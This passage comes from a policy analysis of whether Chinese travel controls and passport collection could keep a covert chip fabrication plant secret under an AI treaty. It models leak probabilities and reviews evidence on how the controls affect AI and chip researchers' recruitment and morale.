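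The same problem could arise with the Shenzhen recruits who reportedly received Chinese passports while keeping a foreign nationality. Song and Guan explain that a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality, even if he keeps his Chinese documents. If these recruits lost it and never formally regained it, the Order's exit bans might not legally cover them, though border officers might stop them anyway.

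Foreign suppliers would be even harder to control. A plant that used imported machines might need foreign engineers to repair them, and those engineers would go home to countries where China could not stop them from talking. A plant with only Chinese equipment would avoid this risk, but its machines might be less capable.

### Covering a whole workforce

The reported lists at AI and chip companies cover selected experts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. A register could easily include them all, but it would omit most of the operators, cleaners and drivers at any one plant. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, said in March 2025 that it employed more than 3,000 people at its Arizona site, where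 one fab was in production.

Order No. 841 is poorly suited to stopping a workforce of 3,000 from leaving China, because a ministry using the technology clause would need to find a breach by each worker. It could use the older national security ground instead, but it would still have to enter every name in the border database.

Passport collection avoids these individual decisions, and Chinese employers already use it on a large scale. The South China Morning Post's *China’s expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* (2024) draws on dozens of published regulations and several anonymous sources. It reports that travel restrictions cover almost all civil servants, most employees of state-owned companies and the leaders of universities and hospitals. Police and border authorities receive constant updates to the list of people covered.

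Mangya, a county in Qinghai province, pledged in April 2024 to ensure that none of its more than 1,000 officials held overseas travel documents. The officials made up over 5 per cent of the county's population. If a remote county can do this, a chip plant's personnel department could probably do the same for three times as many people.

Deccan Herald reports that some government contractors, as well as schoolteachers and hospital staff, have had to hand in their passports, and that some cities make retirees wait two years to get theirs back. *One Passport, Two Systems* reports that authorities in the Tibet Autonomous Region have since 2012 ordered the confiscation of all ordinary passports held by registered residents.

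Many young technicians may never have had a passport, in which case the police would have to control new applications. They already do this in some places. Human Rights Watch found that applicants from dozens of localities that the authorities associate with online fraud or illegal emigration needed extra documents, such as bank statements and employment contracts. Some needed approval from several police and Party offices, and some gave up applying. Officials could apply similar rules to people who worked at a particular plant.

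Employers can also be very strict about approving trips. An official in south-eastern China told the South China Morning Post that her employer would not let her attend her son's graduation at Oxford because there was no precedent.

To cover everyone, the controls would have to extend beyond the plant's current staff. If each of 3,000 employees had a spouse and one child, a family rule would add 6,000 people. If 300 employees left each year and were replaced, the plant would have 6,000 former employees after 20 years. The construction workers would know where the building was, though perhaps not what it was for. China could probably manage these numbers, but officials' ability to collect workers' passports does not show that the workers would keep quiet.

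A smaller plant would be easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for the next few years. But if developers came to need fewer or simpler chips to build a dangerous AI system, a smaller, simpler fab could be enough to break a treaty, and it would probably have fewer employees who could reveal it.

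### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how well the controls would have to work. Suppose a covert fab has 3,000 staff, all of whom know its secret. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of informing a foreign government, and the secret has to last five years.

If each of 3,000 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance of informing each year, the expected number of disclosures over five years is 3,000 × 5 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5. The chance that nobody informs in those 15,000 person-years is (1 − 1/10,000)^15,000, or about 22 per cent, so the chance of at least one disclosure is about 78 per cent, even though any given employee has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of informing over the five years.

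| Reduction in each person's chance of informing | Expected disclosures in five years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 78% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 97% | 0.045 | 4% |

The controls would have to prevent about 97 per cent of disclosures to bring the risk below 5 per cent. Travel controls alone could not do that unless almost every disclosure required a trip.

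Contact began abroad in seven of the 13 published Chinese spy cases. If travel controls prevented only that share of disclosures, there would still be about a 50 per cent chance of at least one from the fab. The published cases are a skewed sample, so the true share could be higher or lower. Travel controls might also prevent some disclosures by people who make contact from home, since a spy like Huang may later need to meet his handlers abroad.

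Suppose instead that travel controls prevented 60 per cent of disclosures. Phone restrictions, isolated teams, bonuses and the threat of punishment would then have to prevent more than 90 per cent of the rest.

#### How realistic is 1 in 10,000?

There is no good estimate of the yearly chance that a Chinese chip worker would expose a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, derived rates from three American secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld treatment from men with syphilis.

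Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. He used that assumption, the number of people involved and the years that had passed to estimate the yearly chance that any one person would leak the secret. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million, for PRISM, and the highest was 245 in a million, for the FBI laboratory.

The invented rate lies between the PRISM and FBI rates, but that range is too wide to be much help. The chance of at least one disclosure in five years among the example's 3,000 staff would be 6 per cent at the PRISM rate and 97 per cent at the FBI rate.

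Grimes deliberately made his low estimate of the leak rate generous to the people keeping the secret. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as if they knew about PRISM, although far fewer probably did. Even at that rate, he calculates that keeping the risk of exposure within 5 per cent for five years limits a secret to 2,531 people. For 20 years, the limit is 628.

Chinese staff could be much less likely to talk than the three American whistleblowers, because China executes some people who sell secrets. But foreign governments offer their informants money and resettlement, which did not motivate the Americans. A travel ban would at least have made Edward Snowden's disclosure of PRISM riskier, because he travelled to Hong Kong to meet reporters.

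#### When people know different amounts

The example assumes that all 3,000 people know the secret, but managers would try to prevent that. If only 300 knew, the chance of a disclosure would fall to 14 per cent, the same as if all 3,000 knew but each was 90 per cent less likely to inform. If only 100 knew, it would be just under 5 per cent. Limiting who knows the secret could therefore protect the plant as much as very effective travel controls.

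Limiting knowledge that far would be difficult in a fab. A technician who maintains an etching machine knows that the plant makes chips. He may not know that the government has hidden it from treaty inspectors, but if inspectors regularly visited every declared fab, he might wonder why none came to his. Managers could tell the staff that the plant made military chips exempt from inspection. That story would discourage questions, but everyone who heard it would know that the plant was worth spying on.

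Former employees, however, would raise the risk. If 300 people left each year and managers replaced them, the number of people who knew the secret would grow from 3,000 to 4,500 over the five years. At the original rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disclosure would rise from 78 to 85 per cent.

#### When people do not act independently

The calculation also treats each person's decision as independent, but an unpaid bonus or the arrest of a popular manager could anger hundreds of people at once.

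Suppose the workforce is equally likely to be content, so that nobody informs, or resentful, so that each person's yearly chance of informing doubles. The expected number of disclosures is still 1.5, but the chance of at least one falls from 78 to 48 per cent because all the disclosures come from the resentful case. A resentful workforce would have an 80 per cent chance of producing two or more.

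Clustering therefore makes the fab more likely to stay secret, but it also makes it more likely that a second disclosure will support any first one. Managers should therefore worry about morale across the whole plant as well as look for individual spies.

### Would anyone believe the first informant?

A single disclosure may not expose the fab. The CIA was slow to trust Tolkachev, and The Sunday Times did not take Vanunu's photographs at face value. An engineer who sent an anonymous message from Shanghai would be easier to ignore than either man.

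If foreign governments believed only one disclosure in three, the expected number of believed disclosures in the example would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and the chance of at least one would be 39 per cent. If travel controls also prevented 60 per cent of disclosures, that chance would fall to 18 per cent. The controls could lower the chance further by making it harder for analysts to question an informant in person.

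Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also argues that leaks often fail to convince experts or the press, citing apparent confessions to involvement in the assassination of President Kennedy. Those confessions are a poor guide to a covert fab, because they may have been false and nobody could check them by visiting a building. If someone revealed a fab's address, foreign analysts could photograph the site and look for gas tanks, water treatment equipment and power lines, and a treaty partner could ask to inspect it.

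Removing a fab's equipment also takes more than a few days, so managers could not easily disguise the plant as, say, a furniture factory if an inspection followed quickly. It would be easier to hide if they built it inside or beside a declared fab, because an informant would then have to explain which part was illegal.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. A similar channel for chip workers would make informing safer, but analysts would find it harder to question an anonymous source. The government hiding the plant could also send false reports through the channel until other states tired of demanding inspections that found nothing. A good channel would therefore need a way to ask informants follow-up questions without learning their names.

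Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, points out that many secrets need to last only until their keepers have achieved their aim. In the worked example, the chance of a disclosure reaches 50 per cent after about two years and four months without controls. With a 60 per cent reduction, it takes almost six years to reach that level. If the fab could make enough chips in three years, controls that only delayed exposure might be enough for the government running it.

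### What the controls themselves reveal

Strict controls could draw attention to the people they are meant to hide, as the passport collection at DeepSeek did. If 50 well-known lithography engineers stopped publishing, attending conferences and visiting old colleagues, foreign governments might suspect a secret chip project, much as a Soviet physicist guessed in 1942 that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

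Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring relevant experts to confirm that they are not working on covert national projects. Inspectors could then ask China where the 50 engineers worked and check whether they were there, without needing any of them to talk. The lists that Chinese officials use to control specialists could help if a treaty required China to share them.

But as travel controls spread, any one restriction becomes less informative, because someone who cannot go abroad might work on a commercial chatbot or teach at a primary school.

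Passport collection is less useful for identifying a covert fab if ordinary fabs do it too. If, to use invented numbers, nine in ten covert fabs collected passports but only one in a hundred ordinary fabs did, learning that a fab collected them would multiply the odds that it was covert by 90. If half of ordinary fabs collected them, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.8, and an analyst would learn almost nothing.

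Formal exit bans would conceal a secret plant's engineers less well than passport collection. China's internet regulator told the public that Order No. 841 targets people involved in illegal cross-border activity and not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). A chip engineer under such a ban would therefore stand out, while one whose employer held his passport would not, because millions of public employees are in the same position.

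Ordinary employers do not give staff false names or forbid them to say where they work, so a covert fab that did would stand out if anyone heard about these measures. Its managers would have to choose between the strictest controls and the least conspicuous ones. They might copy the travel rules of a nearby declared fab and use the unusual measures only inside the building, where fewer outsiders would notice.

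A treaty could make it harder for common travel controls to hide the engineers at a secret chip plant. In 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 allowed weapons inspectors to interview Iraqis outside Iraq and to help their families leave with them. If a chip treaty contained a similar clause, China would have to let inspectors interview a selected engineer abroad or explain its refusal. A refusal would be suspicious even if thousands of other engineers were under the same travel rules. China might not accept such a clause, since it would also let foreign governments question engineers about legitimate trade secrets.

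### The secrets that nobody can count

Almost every case in this comparison is known because somebody talked, an investigator caught a spy or a government later opened its records. A covert laboratory whose staff all kept quiet would not appear in the comparison. Hagen points out that nobody can work out what share of conspiracies fail without knowing how many succeed, and the successful ones are by definition uncounted.

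This is a serious problem for Grimes's estimates, because all three of his cases ended in exposure. He accepts that this may have made his leak rates too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly. Watergate does not help his argument, however, since people know about it only because it too was exposed.

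Hagen also thinks professional secret-keepers may be less likely to leak than the political operatives in the best-known scandals. He notes that intelligence agencies run operations continuously and the public rarely hears of them. Cleared staff at a Chinese fab might be more like intelligence officers than Watergate burglars, although a technician hired to maintain pumps did not choose a career in secrecy.

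Leaks can also remain unknown to the public. A foreign intelligence service that recruits an engineer at a secret plant has good reason to hide it, so the plant may look secure even though another government knows about it. If the Soviet authorities had never caught Tolkachev, the public might still not know about him.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, kept its work secret from the American public but not from the Soviet Union. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked all of them. The public did not learn of the bomb until the United States used it in August 1945. By then the Soviet Union already knew a great deal, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to work on the project with a British team. His spying did not become public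 until 1950.

For a chip treaty, a leak to a rival government matters more than one to the press. Judging by known leaks probably overstates how often secret programmes become public, but it could understate how often foreign governments find out about them. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Archives provide a fairer sample of secrets than scandals do, because governments open many records after a set number of years whether or not the secret leaked. There is no known informant from the Lanzhou uranium plant, which suggests that a large workforce can keep a secret from a determined rival for at least a few years. However, the American files are incomplete, and Lanzhou's workers were far more isolated than chip engineers are today.

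## What the controls cost in recruitment and morale

Travel controls could drive away some of the engineers China most wants to keep, because people who value their freedom may leave before the controls apply to them or decide not to return from abroad. Several commentators predict this, but nobody has yet measured it. Most of the available figures predate the 2026 controls, and they cover AI researchers rather than the process engineers a fab would need.

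### The predicted costs

The reported approval rule gives ambitious researchers a reason to leave early. Agencies select people whose work they consider important, so someone who hopes to work abroad is better off leaving before the agencies take an interest. Bloomberg predicted such early departures in September 2026, according to Internetua. Heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* made the same prediction after Bloomberg's earlier report in May, and added that Chinese companies could become less attractive to people who want international careers. Others might stay in China but avoid important work. A researcher who could either train DeepSeek's next model or improve an online shop's recommendations might choose the shop if that job let him travel.

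The controls may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that moves back to China "might be one way journeys". A researcher in California could once try a job in Beijing for two years and go back if it disappointed her. Accepting that job is a much bigger risk if she can no longer count on being allowed to leave.

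Manus moved to Singapore too late to keep its founders beyond the reach of Chinese authorities. As a result, other founders who want to sell to an American company might now incorporate abroad from the start and hire few people in China.

Employers may also have to pay engineers more to make up for the travel restrictions and surveillance. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them, but competition between Chinese companies could explain that without travel controls.

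Researchers who cannot travel also miss conferences and collaborators. The Next Web expects the passport requirement to complicate international collaboration, which it calls a historical strength of Chinese academic AI research. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, who worries about the "tacit layer", the know-how people pick up by working together. Li expects founders and elite researchers to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. That may be true of visa barriers, but China's approval lists reportedly start with the elite.

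Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks restrictions on skilled workers will do more damage than restrictions on capital. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) quotes her as saying that a process engineer who cannot board a plane is hard to replace. But the engineer would still be available to a fab in China, so the loss would fall on the company's overseas plants and customers. Prior also quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who warns that the new controls could weaken confidence in the economy and speed up capital flight.

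### Where AI researchers work

The largest dataset comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang used self-reported career histories to trace more than 10,000 of these authors from first degree to current employer. They counted anyone whose first degree came from a Chinese university as Chinese in origin.

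In this sample, 41 per cent worked in China, up from 27 per cent in 2022, and 34 per cent worked in the United States, down from 46 per cent. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from 57 to 69 per cent over the same three years.

The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and got nearly the same result. In its sample, 68 per cent of researchers with a first degree from China had stayed there, compared with about a third in 2019. The share of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had returned rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025.

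These figures are too early to show the effect of most of the reported controls on AI staff. Only the DeepSeek restrictions and the advice against visiting the United States predate the December 2025 conference.

Later data will also be hard to interpret. If the approval rule stops people from leaving, the share of Chinese researchers working in China will rise, just as it would if they were happy to stay. A fall in the share of foreign-trained researchers who return would be better evidence that the controls hurt recruitment, since exit controls can't force people who are already abroad to come back.

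The conference sample may overstate China's share of leading researchers. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to get promoted, while much of America's best talent works at companies that publish little.

Some of the figures also include moves made years ago, though they look like counts of recent moves. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) opens with 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every one who made the opposite journey. The ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with American-origin researchers working in China, whenever they moved. Carnegie's "net loss" of 1,729 researchers for China also reflects moves over whole careers, since it roughly matches the gap between the 57 per cent of the sample who took their first degree in China and the 41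 per cent who work there.

The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Most of that period came before the reported controls on private companies, and American visa policy also changed during that time.

#### The hundred who were in America in 2019

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, 100 of whom had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

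The ten who returned were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading posts at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI in 2023. Deterring even a few people like him could do China a lot of harm, but the loss would be hard to see in the data. Ten returns in six years is fewer than two a year, so if the controls halved the rate, the group would have about one fewer return a year, a drop that could easily happen by chance.

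The effect on returns could also take years to appear. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which covers 10,969 researchers, puts the typical delay before Chinese researchers return at seven to ten years. On that schedule, many students who finish doctorates abroad in 2026 will not decide whether to return until the 2030s.

### DeepSeek's authors before and after the passport collection

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. They gathered the data in February 2025, a month before The Information reported the passport collection, so the study describes the company before that report.

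Career histories were available for 201 of the 223 authors. More than half, 111, had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for one year. Of the nine with five or more years in the United States, only three still had an American affiliation.

These results are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so they were bound to find many who had returned, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already settled at American institutions. Neither sample gives the return rate for Chinese researchers as a whole.

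In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update by Johnston and Zegart that added DeepSeek's papers from December 2025 and April 2026. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2 per cent a year earlier. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China.

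The share of DeepSeek researchers with purely Chinese careers fell slightly as the company grew, which is mild evidence against a large effect on recruitment. If researchers with foreign experience had started to avoid the company, that share should have risen. But an author list does not show when anyone was hired, and some of the new authors may have joined before the passport collection. The update also used a stricter rule for including authors, so the two groups are not fully comparable.

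OpenAlex also seems to have confused some people who share a name. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the DeepSeek authors' current affiliations, but people who had just helped build a language model are unlikely to be at either. Errors like these would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are.

| Source | People studied | Latest data | Could it show an effect of the controls? |
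|---|---|---|---|
| Zegart and Johnston | Authors of DeepSeek's first five papers | February 2025 | No, but it is a baseline for DeepSeek |
| Hoover Institution | Authors of seven DeepSeek papers | April 2026 papers | Possibly, for passport collection at DeepSeek; too early for Order No. 841 |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States in 2019 | Late 2025 | Only a very large effect of the 2025 measures |
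| Carnegie Endowment | More than 10,000 NeurIPS authors | 2025 conference | Too early for the 2026 controls |
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 NeurIPS authors | 2025 conference | Too early for the 2026 controls |

None of these sources includes figures on how many people turned down a job at DeepSeek or chose a less sensitive employer. Those figures would be much more informative about recruitment, but probably only the companies and their recruiters have them.

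### Conferences

Missed conferences should be easier to count than missed hires, but lists of accepted papers do not show who was absent, because a researcher without a passport can still write a paper and have a co-author present it.

The 2025 measures evidently did not stop Chinese companies from recruiting abroad. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor of NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025, and that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou also had booths there, where they hoped to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities. However, some of the recruiters may have lived in the United States, where ByteDance has offices.

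There appear to be no public figures on how many researchers travelled from China to the main AI conferences in 2026. Even if fewer did, the travel controls might not be the reason. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology cut funding for travel to NeurIPS in 2026 during a dispute over sanctions, so a researcher might stay home for lack of funding.

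China has also kept scholars in less sensitive fields away from conferences. Michigan Public's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences* (2022) reports that at least five Chinese scholars could not take part in an Asian studies conference in Honolulu. This shows that the practice predates the AI controls, but not how much it harmed the scholars' research.

### Reasons to stay or return anyway

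Engineers who never planned to leave China lose little under the controls. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China. But the Hoover update found that of the company's 31 most experienced researchers, those who had worked on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers. Both could be right, since a short visit abroad can give a researcher a foreign affiliation without a foreign degree.

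China also offers better jobs than it used to. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes Ma calling China's AI industry "formidable". Government programmes such as the Qiming Plan offer returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary by a Financial Times writer, says more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. This is some evidence that founders are not rushing to incorporate abroad, though those who like the Chinese market might still want a company in Singapore.

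American policy has pushed people in the same direction. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, searches of researchers' devices at the border and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. Stan writes that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

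Scientists were returning to China long before DeepSeek's staff handed in their passports. Nearly 20,000 Chinese-born scientists left the United States between 2010 and 2021, according to Asia Times, and departures accelerated after 2018. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that AI researchers were still going back in growing numbers in June 2026.

The share of foreign-trained researchers who return to China could keep rising even if the controls deter some of them. For example, if 35 per cent would have returned without the controls but only 31 per cent did with them, the published figure would still be higher than the 28 per cent of 2025. A study could isolate the effect by comparing people in fields that require travel approval with people in similar fields that don't, but only if it were known which fields the agencies had chosen.

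### Morale

Nobody working under the reported AI and chip controls appears to have spoken publicly about how the controls affect morale. The unnamed sources in the news reports described only the rules and officials' reasons for them, so claims that morale is low at DeepSeek or Alibaba are guesses.

The closest first-hand accounts from AI researchers come from Chinese students in the United States who spoke to Nikkei Asia about where to work, around the time of NeurIPS 2025. A Princeton student considering a job at ByteDance said it was possible to do frontier AI work in China too. A doctoral student in Texas estimated that 70 per cent of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30 per cent returned. The students worried about visas and American suspicion of China, and none of those quoted mentioned Chinese travel controls. But they spoke before Bloomberg reported the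 approval rule, so they may not have known they had much reason to worry about the controls.

The Economist interviewed early-career researchers who had recently moved back to China or gone back and forth. Some complained of long hours and fierce competition, and some thought research conditions were better in America. They still felt that the job market, interesting work and being near their families made the move worthwhile. These people chose to return, so they are probably more positive than those who stayed away.

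People who have lost their freedom to travel describe a more personal loss. The official who missed her son's graduation at Oxford and the retired aircraft worker who could not visit his family abroad were both public-sector employees, and neither complained about their career. Engineers with children or parents abroad may feel much the same. The approval rule for executives' families could make this worse by also restricting relatives, who never chose the job.

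The lack of complaints from engineers is weak evidence that they are content, because an engineer who needs officials' permission to travel has a good reason not to criticise those officials to a reporter.

### Why a secret plant might pay less for the same controls

DeepSeek imposed restrictions on employees who had not expected them when they took their jobs. A covert fab could explain the conditions before hiring anyone, and those who minded most would turn the job down. It could look for engineers who had settled families in China and no wish to work abroad, or who were proud to do secret work for the state. China's nuclear weapons academy goes further by training graduate students inside its own compound. If a covert fab chose its engineers well, the controls might do little harm to morale, at least at first.

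But each refusal would create a security risk. If one candidate in four accepted, recruiters would have to approach 12,000 people to hire 3,000, and the 9,000 who declined would know that someone was offering unusual conditions for chip work. Recruiters could keep the conditions vague until people had signed, but then the fab, like DeepSeek, would have staff who had never agreed to the controls.

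Money is less of an obstacle. Soltysyak, the Russian officer at Baikonur, received 20 per cent more pay for accepting a possible travel ban. If a covert fab offered 50 per cent extra to 3,000 people who would otherwise earn an average of 400,000 yuan a year, the extra pay would cost 600 million yuan, or roughly $86 million, a year. That is small compared with the billions of dollars it takes to build an advanced fab, and the government would have no shareholders to persuade. But an AI company trying to keep a star researcher has to compete with American technology companies, which Walsh points out offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

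An open AI company also has more to lose from isolation than a covert fab does. Its researchers build their reputations by publishing and giving talks, and its managers need to meet foreign customers and investors. A covert fab would have to keep its staff away from most of these people even without travel restrictions. Its engineers could still read foreign research, but they would miss the informal advice that Li calls tacit. Missing that advice would matter most at a plant trying to move to a more advanced process, and least at one repeating steps its engineers had already mastered elsewhere.

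The fab's advantage could shrink over time. An engineer who was happy to accept confinement at 28 may feel differently at 35, with an ageing parent in Vancouver or a child who wants to study abroad. At an open company he could resign and join a rival. If a covert fab's managers kept him from leaving, he could become as resentful as Qian Xuesen. Poor morale would also make leaks more likely, so generous leave, good housing and an honest release date might help managers more than another layer of surveillance.

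If the government spread passport collection to ordinary chip and AI companies to make the fab less conspicuous, those companies would lose recruits and their engineers would miss conferences. Restricting 3,000 volunteers at one plant might do little harm, but restricting tens of thousands of engineers across the industry could slow the open companies that China relies on to compete with the United States.
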